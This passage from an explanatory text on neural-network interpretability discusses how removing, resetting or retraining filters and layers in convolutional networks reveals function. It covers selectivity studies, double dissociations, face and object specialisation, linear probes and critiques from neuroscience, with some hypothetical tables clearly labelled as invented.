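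Tian recommends repeating the analysis on a network trained to normalise each position separately, which takes one extra training run. If the conclusion changes, the original figure included the effect of normalisation. The problem should be smaller where labels switch often, because the summary is less useful there. VGG and ResNet models that use batch normalisation with stored statistics belong with the third row of the table, so this effect is no reason to doubt their layer scans. In an image network that computes group or instance normalisation over whole feature maps, information can similarly pass between distant positions, but Tian did not test image classifiers.

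### Which network the result describes

Tian writes that deletion overstates what the blocks contribute. However, retraining produces a different network, so its results cannot refute the evidence from removal about how the original works. The original did lose 35 points without its later blocks. Suppose a network recognises fur in layer 7, and a new one trained without that layer learns to recognise fur in layer 6. Retraining would show no loss, although layer 7 was essential to the original.

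Tian accepts that the two methods "answer different questions" and that removal is appropriate when nothing else disappears with the component. The objection is that the 35 points measure the effect of removing the blocks together with their normalisation layers, not the effect of losing only the wider view that the blocks' convolutions provide.

The same limit applies to resets. Zhang and colleagues suggest using robust layers to improve generalisation bounds, which are mathematical guarantees about a network's error on new data. If training a layer makes no difference, its weights need not count towards the network's complexity. But they acknowledge that such a guarantee would cover the network with those layers reset, not the trained network.

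Combining the tests on one layer gives more information than any single test. The best comparison resets the same filters that the scan removes. The following are hypothetical losses for three layers that look identical in a removal scan.

| Layer | Half the filters removed | Same half reset | New network trained with half the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| B | 50 points | 45 points | 1 point |
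| C | 50 points | 45 points | 30 points |

The network depends on the output of layer A's filters, but untrained filters work well enough there. The trained network also depends on what layer B's filters learned, although a new network can learn the task with half as many filters in that layer. For layer C, the task may require the full width. However, the new network may have trained badly, so a researcher should try other learning rates and longer training before accepting that explanation.

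Resetting takes no more computation than removal, but it requires the weights from before training, so anyone training a network for such a study should save them. If the network started from ImageNet weights, resetting to those weights tests only what the later training added. A reset network with batch normalisation also needs recalibration. Retraining takes far more computation. Covering 13 layers at nine levels of removal would require training 117 new networks. At 160 passes through 50,000 images per network, the training would process 936 million images, 80 times as many as the removal scan of 1,170 tests described earlier. Retraining therefore makes sense only for the few layers on which a claim depends.

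## Testing whether a sensitive layer holds a particular function

To show that a layer holds a particular function, a researcher has to name an ability, such as telling dog breeds apart, and measure it separately. If the researcher measures only overall accuracy, resetting the layer or retraining the network cannot show which ability the layer supports. Removing part of the layer should harm the named ability much more than it harms other abilities, and much more than the same amount of damage elsewhere in the network does. The pattern should also recur in networks retrained from new starting weights.

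### Parts that everything depends on

A computer needs its power supply to show pictures, but it needs it just as much to play sound and save files. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a neuropsychologist who tests a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows to various parts. She selects the few that have a specific problem with video, finds that they share damage to the video card, and concludes that the card is necessary for video. If she had instead selected every computer with a blank screen, many of them might have had a broken power supply. The tale's moral is that even a full map of necessary parts would not explain how the computer works.

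In a network without skip connections, removing all of a layer's kernels reduces every class to chance, so it can't show whether the layer holds a particular function. Removing only some of the kernels can be more informative, though the damage may still be general. For example, AlexNet's fragile first layer supplies simple features such as edges to all later layers, so removing half its weights could harm most classes at once. In a residual network, removing even a whole block can reveal a specific function, because the shortcut still carries information past the block, which may preserve other abilities.

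In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) identified one set of language-model weights that mattered for English, Chinese and French alike, and other sets that mattered mainly for one language. Setting the top 1% of the shared set to zero raised one model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. They also used six models' internal signals to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to a story in their native language. Removing the shared weights reduced the correlation between the predictions and the scans by 60% on average. Removing the weights for one language did far less damage, and mainly weakened the predictions for native speakers of that language.

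### Two layers and two abilities

*Methods matter*, a guide to lesion research techniques, defines standard terms for damage with specific effects. A dissociation occurs when damage to one area impairs function A but not function B. If damage to a different area impairs B but not A, the two results together are a double dissociation.

The table below shows invented results for three networks that sort photographs of animals and vehicles. In each network, a researcher removes a quarter of the filters from layer 5, restores them, and does the same to layer 9. The figures are the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

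| Network | Layer 5 damaged: animals | Layer 5 damaged: vehicles | Layer 9 damaged: animals | Layer 9 damaged: vehicles | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 38 | 5 | 4 | General damage |
| Q | 40 | 5 | 6 | 4 | Single dissociation |
| R | 40 | 5 | 6 | 35 | Double dissociation |

If the test set had equal numbers of animal and vehicle photographs, an ordinary scan would average the losses in the two abilities. Removing kernels from layer 5 would then lower the score by 39 points in network P and 22.5 in Q and R, so the layer would look most important in P, where it is least specific. In R, removing kernels from layer 9 would lower the score by 20.5 points, so layers 5 and 9 would look almost equally sensitive, though they support different abilities.

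The single dissociation in network Q may arise because telling animals apart is harder than telling vehicles apart, so any serious damage affects it first. The damage to layer 9 in Q was too mild to test this. Network R rules out this explanation, because damage to its layer 9 harms its ability to tell vehicles apart far more than its ability to tell animals apart.

A researcher can summarise the pattern by taking the animal loss minus the vehicle loss for each layer and comparing the results:

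D = (animal loss − vehicle loss in layer 5) − (animal loss − vehicle loss in layer 9)

D is 2 − 1 = 1 in network P, 35 − 2 = 33 in Q, and 35 − (−29) = 64 in R. A large D is not enough to show a double dissociation, because the two differences must also have opposite signs. They do in R (35 and −29), but in Q both are positive (35 and 2).

Damage to layer 5 still lowers network R's score on vehicles by 5 points, so that layer contributes something to both abilities. A report of such a result can accurately say that an ability "depends much more on" a layer, but not that it "is located only in" that layer. The two abilities should also have similar intact scores and chance levels, because an ability that starts 80 points above chance can lose 40 points, while one that starts 20 points above it cannot.

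### What to compare the damage with

Suppose the researcher chose the 64 filters removed from layer 5 because they respond strongly to animals. Removing random sets of 64 filters from the same layer shows whether that choice mattered. If the random sets lower animal accuracy by 10 points and vehicle accuracy by 3, the chosen filters have a special role in recognising animals. If the random sets lower them by 38 and 5 points, almost any 64 filters would have given the same result, and recognising animals would depend on layer 5 as a whole rather than on those filters in particular.

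A claim about the layer therefore needs a second control, similar damage to other layers. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* gives an example of what can go wrong without one. After researchers found that damage to Broca's area impaired speech production, some assumed that patients with this impairment must have damage there. But speech depends on several connected regions, so the symptom shows only that some part of the system is damaged. Similarly, if damage to layer 5 impairs recognition of animals, but damage to layers 4, 6 and 7 has the same effect, the result does not show that layer 5 has a special role in recognizing animals.

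The random sets should match the chosen set in activity as well as size, because filters that are rarely active contribute little and removing them usually does little harm. Networks with batch normalisation should be recalibrated before the comparison, because a disturbed signal can also affect some classes more than others.

If someone tests every filter on animal images and selects the 64 whose removal does the most harm, some will be selected partly because of chance variation in the images. Measuring their joint effect on the same images exaggerates it, so the final test needs new images. Searching for a double dissociation after the scan carries a similar risk. With 13 layers and 100 classes, there are 78 pairs of layers and 4,950 pairs of classes, or 386,100 combinations, and some will look like double dissociations by chance. Naming the abilities in advance or confirming the pattern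 in a new network avoids this.

Repeating the test on new networks is simpler for a layer than for a filter, because layer 5 has the same position in every copy. Filter 115 in one copy has no particular relation to filter 115 in another, so the researcher has to find the filters again in each copy using the same rule. General sensitivity also varies between copies. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the same CIFAR-10 images, varying the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. As they removed more channels, the five networks that did worst on new images lost accuracy faster than the five that did best. A steep loss of accuracy in a single copy may therefore reflect how well that copy learned to generalise.

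### Whether selective filters matter

Researchers have often tried to read a filter's function from the images that activate it. If a filter responds mostly to buses, it seems natural to conclude that the network uses it to recognise buses. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such filters are especially important by calculating a class selectivity index for each one:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

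Here μ_max is the filter's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A filter that averages 6 on buses and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 0 means equal activity for every class, and 1 means activity for only one class.

Researchers removed neurons one at a time from a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, and channels from an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They recorded how each removal changed the overall loss on test images. The rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10. Removing highly selective neurons or channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones, and on CIFAR-10 it tended to do less.

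Depth could have produced the negative correlation, because selectivity rose towards the later layers while removals from early layers did more harm. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found that most of the negative relationship came from the early layers. The later layers showed no relationship. They got similar results when they replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which can also be high for a channel that carries information about several classes.

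They removed a channel by setting its output to zero. In their CIFAR-10 networks, this did less damage than replacing the channel with its average map. Li and Janson found the reverse in a language model. The difference may arise because zero is a common value after ReLU.

Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying them could be a misleading way to understand it. However, they measured only the effect of removing units on all classes together. They also noted that selectivity for a class is different from selectivity for a feature. A filter that detects wheels may respond to buses, bicycles and tractors, so it can have low class selectivity even though its role is quite specific.

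*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the removals but measured accuracy on each class separately. It used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One filter in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the filters in that layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class, while no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as a point.

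Part of these losses could be chance, since the worst of 365 class results will look bad even if removing the filter had little effect. As a control, Zhou and colleagues mixed the layer's filters into the same number of random combinations, removed one combination at a time, and converted the result back to the original filters. Removing an original filter generally harmed the worst-hit class more than removing a random combination did. Both losses are for the worst-hit of all the classes, so chance should inflate them in the same way.

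They also removed filters in groups, choosing at each step the filter whose removal most hurt performance on a given class. Removing five filters lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. The random sets were not chosen by searching for the most harmful filters, however, so testing the selected filters on new images would give a fairer estimate of the difference between selected and random filters.

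A filter's selectivity poorly predicted how much overall accuracy fell when the filter was removed, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the largest drop on any one class well. To test whether this held across training runs, Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet on Places. They used filters from three copies to learn a rule for predicting, from a filter's response to each class, which class would lose the most accuracy if the filter were removed. In the other two copies, the rule was correct for 38% of the filters, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

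The location of these specific effects depended on training. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half the channels of the last convolutional layer during training, removing any single channel from that layer afterwards did much less harm to the class it affected most, but removing single channels from the previous layer did more harm. The network's overall accuracy was about 2% lower, so the change in training had moved part of the class-specific dependence to the previous layer without greatly changing what the network could do.

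Neither study could show whether a network has to develop selective filters in order to work well. Removing a filter tests only a network that has learned to use it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore controlled selectivity during training by changing the quantity the network minimises:

training loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective filters and a positive α rewards them. Twenty copies were trained at each setting. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy 51.6% with α = 0. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before the advantage disappeared. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity about 20-fold lowered accuracy by roughly 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, and the strongest reward cut the ResNet-18's accuracy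 to about 25%.

A network might satisfy the selectivity penalty by spreading a selective signal over several filters, so that no single filter looks selective. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of filters with the highest selectivity. The highest value they found also fell as the penalty increased, so training had not simply spread the selectivity across filters. In the last two convolutional layers, however, this value was almost the same at every penalty setting, so those layers could still supply strongly class-specific signals to the final classifier through combinations of filters.

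These three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Morcos and colleagues show that selectivity does not identify the filters that matter most for overall accuracy. The class-by-class results show that an ordinary AlexNet can depend heavily on one filter for a few classes. Leavitt and Morcos show that a network trained differently can do about as well with much less selective filters. Their result is consistent with the bed filter being important in the AlexNet that had one, but it means that finding such a filter in one network is no reason to expect it in every network that can recognise bedrooms.

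Leavitt and Morcos point out that removing a filter does not always harm the class that the filter responds to most. A claim about function should therefore rest on the measured harm to each class, with the filter's preferred images as supporting evidence.

### Separate filters for faces and objects

The best evidence for localised functions in a convolutional network comes from Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. They tested whether a network would develop something like the human brain's face-specialised regions without being designed to do so. Networks trained only on faces or only on objects were poor at recognising the other category. A network trained on both tasks developed largely separate sets of filters for them.

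In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) studied a VGG-16 trained to recognise 1,714 people and 423 categories of object. They ranked the filters in a layer by how much their removal harmed each task, then removed the top 20% for faces or the top 20% for objects, which is about 102 of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer. They report how removing each set affected the task it was ranked for.

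| Filters removed from the last convolutional layer | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% for faces | Faces | 92.54% | 30.45% | 62.09 points |
| Top 20% for objects | Objects | 52.34% | 21.19% | 31.15 points |

Miao and Dobs state the loss on faces as 59.8 points, but the accuracies they report differ by 62.09 points. The proportional losses are similar, at 67% for faces and 60% for objects. Removing each set of kernels had a much smaller effect on the other task, which makes this a double dissociation.

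Both removals take the same number of filters from the same layer, so neither the amount of damage nor its depth can explain why one impairs face recognition and the other object recognition. A difference in difficulty cannot explain it either, because the harder task would then suffer more from both removals. Dobs and colleagues also trained networks on other visual categories and found varying degrees of separation, so training on two tasks does not always divide a network as clearly as it did for faces and objects.

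The two functions are in different filters of the same layer. Removing random filters from this layer would impair both tasks, so the damage would look general. The separation was strongest in the last convolutional layer. The finding therefore supports a claim about groups of filters late in the network, but it does not show that one layer handles faces and another handles objects.

After the removal, the network still recognized faces with 30.45% accuracy. Guessing among 1,714 people would succeed about 0.06% of the time, so the remaining filters supplied a lot of information about faces.

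Miao and Dobs then tested whether the network could learn to work without its specialised filters. When they retrained it on both tasks with the face filters permanently switched off, it recovered its original accuracy, and it also recovered when they switched off both the face and object filters. When they removed the filters only at the start of retraining and let them relearn, the object filters largely resumed their former role. The face filters did so more fully after retraining on both tasks than after retraining on faces alone.

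They conclude that the specialised filters are not strictly necessary for performance, which is true of the architecture but not of the original network. They did not identify which filters took over, so the recovery could have come from a new specialised group or from small changes across many filters. Every experiment also started from the same trained network. Repeating the experiments on networks from several training runs would show whether a similar division appears each time.

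### Information that the network does not use

A common alternative to removal is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to identify an image's class from the activity of part of a network. If the probe succeeds, that part contains information about the class, but the rest of the network may not use it.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probes with removal in AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet. For each class, they divided a layer's units into 16 equal-sized groups by how strongly each unit preferred the class and how active it was in general. They trained a probe on each group, and also switched the group off and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes. They tested 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in the other networks.

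Probes worked best on units that strongly preferred the class and on units that strongly preferred other classes. But removal did the most harm when the group of units was both highly selective for the class and highly active, and many groups that supported an accurate probe could be removed with little effect. This was clearest in AlexNet and VGG-16. In the other two networks, more of the groups mattered, and highly active units were important in MobileNetV2 whether or not they were selective.

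The method of removal may explain part of the mismatch. A unit that responds more strongly to other classes often has near-zero output on images of the target class. A probe can use that low output as evidence of the target class, but setting the unit to zero changes almost nothing. Hayne and colleagues measured the damage on images of the target class, where this problem is greatest. Replacing the unit's output with its average over all images would better test whether the network uses the low output.

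The most important layer also varied from class to class in AlexNet. For bookcases, removing a group in the third convolutional layer did the most damage, lowering the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places. For juncos, a kind of small bird, the most damaging removal was in the second-last layer, and no removal lowered the rank by more than 60 places. Group sizes differed between layers, which makes it hard to compare layers for a single class. But size cannot explain why the most important layer differs between classes, because the groups in any one layer were the same size for every class compared.

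Hayne and colleagues chose new groups of units for each class, so the result looks like a double dissociation between layers but doesn't complete the test for one. A researcher would still need to remove the bookcase group and measure how much worse the network classifies juncos, then remove the junco group and measure the effect on bookcases.

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, used a random control to test channels linked to one part of an image. The paper's method turns each channel's activity back into a picture that shows where in the photograph the channel's signal is concentrated. Shu ranked the channels by how much of this signal fell on the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat, then removed them in that order while the network classified other photographs of Birmans.

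| Order of removal | Probability given to "Birman" with 70% of channels removed |
|---|---|
| Most concentrated on the tail first | 0.61 |
| Random (50 draws) | 0.83 |
| Least concentrated on the tail first | 0.88 |

The number of channels is the same in each row, so the ranking from one photograph did identify channels that mattered more than average for other photographs of the breed. The comparison with the random order shows that most of the gap between 0.61 and 0.88 came from removing the tail channels, which did 0.22 worse than random. Removing the others, as in the third row, did only 0.05 better than random, so the gap wasn't mainly due to harmless channels going first.

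The experiment does not show that these channels specifically recognise tails, or even Birmans. Shu reports the probability of only one class, and the same channels could be just as important for other cats, or for dogs. Measuring the probabilities of those classes as well would test whether the channels are specific to Birmans. The claim about tails could be tested by comparing photographs with the tail visible and hidden, since removing tail detectors should lower the class probability less when the tail is hidden.

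### Transistors and video games

The effect of damage can be precise and repeatable but still be a poor guide to function if the ability being tested is badly chosen. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with a simulation of the MOS 6502, a fully understood chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They removed one of the simulation's 3,510 transistors at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

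Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these were necessary only for Donkey Kong, so by the usual logic of lesion studies, their function would be specific to that game.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to small circuits that do things like add two numbers. A transistor can be necessary for only one of the three games because that game happens to use a circuit in a way the other two do not. A fourth game might need it too. Similarly, a filter could seem specific to bedrooms because the test included few other scenes with beds.

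Jonas and Kording's Donkey Kong example is a stronger criticism of the chosen abilities than of removal itself. A game uses almost every kind of operation the chip can perform, so "playing Donkey Kong" does not correspond to any one circuit. They accept that the experiment could have been more meaningful if they had isolated a single function, for instance by making the processor repeat one mathematical operation. Image classes have a similar weakness, because recognising a bedroom involves beds, windows, walls and much else. A researcher who suspects that a filter detects beds should test it on many scenes with and without beds. Jonas and Kording add that even a correct map of functions would be only an early step towards understanding the chip.

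### When a double dissociation points to the wrong place

Damage to one part of a network also changes the signals that reach other parts. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to the brain network formed by the thalamus and cortex and examined how the resulting loss of activity was distributed. They then applied each standard method of inferring function from lesions to the simulated results. Every method, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

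Suppose filter group A in layer 5 of a convolutional network sends its output mainly to group C in layer 6, and group B sends its output mainly to group D. Group C combines its inputs into a signal that distinguishes animals, and D does the same for vehicles. Removing A harms only animal recognition and removing B harms only vehicle recognition, so layer 5 shows a double dissociation. But animals and vehicles first become distinguishable in layer 6, where C and D combine the inputs that A and B supply.

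Interactions between parts can also make lesion results misleading. In the Sprague effect described earlier, a second lesion restores behaviour that the first disrupted, so the first lesion cannot have destroyed the parts that produce the behaviour. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell reproduced such results in models of the systems that turn an animal towards a target, and their analysis explained why single and double dissociations are unreliable in such systems.

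In 2000 they proposed to remedy the problems with lesion studies by defining functions mathematically and using knowledge of how the parts connect, which they considered necessary but not sufficient. When they tried this on a simple network that reproduced normal, damaged and restored orienting, the effects of lesions did reveal which structures contributed to which functions. Others have responded by damaging parts in many combinations and calculating Shapley values, the approach of *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) accepts that single lesions and double dissociations can mislead, but still treats removal as a central tool for studying brains and artificial networks.

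The remedy is easier to apply to a convolutional network than to a brain, because every connection is known and a researcher can cut any of them. In the example above, the researcher can keep group A and remove only the kernels that link it to group C. If this harms animal recognition as much as removing all of A did, A's contribution to animal recognition passes through C. The researcher can then remove C and measure recognition of both animals and vehicles. If removing C harms only animal recognition, while removing A also harms vehicle recognition through its other connections, C is more specific to animal recognition than A. If both removals harm only animal recognition, and harm it equally, the ability depends on the whole route from A to C, and the removals give no reason to assign it to layer 5 rather than layer 6.
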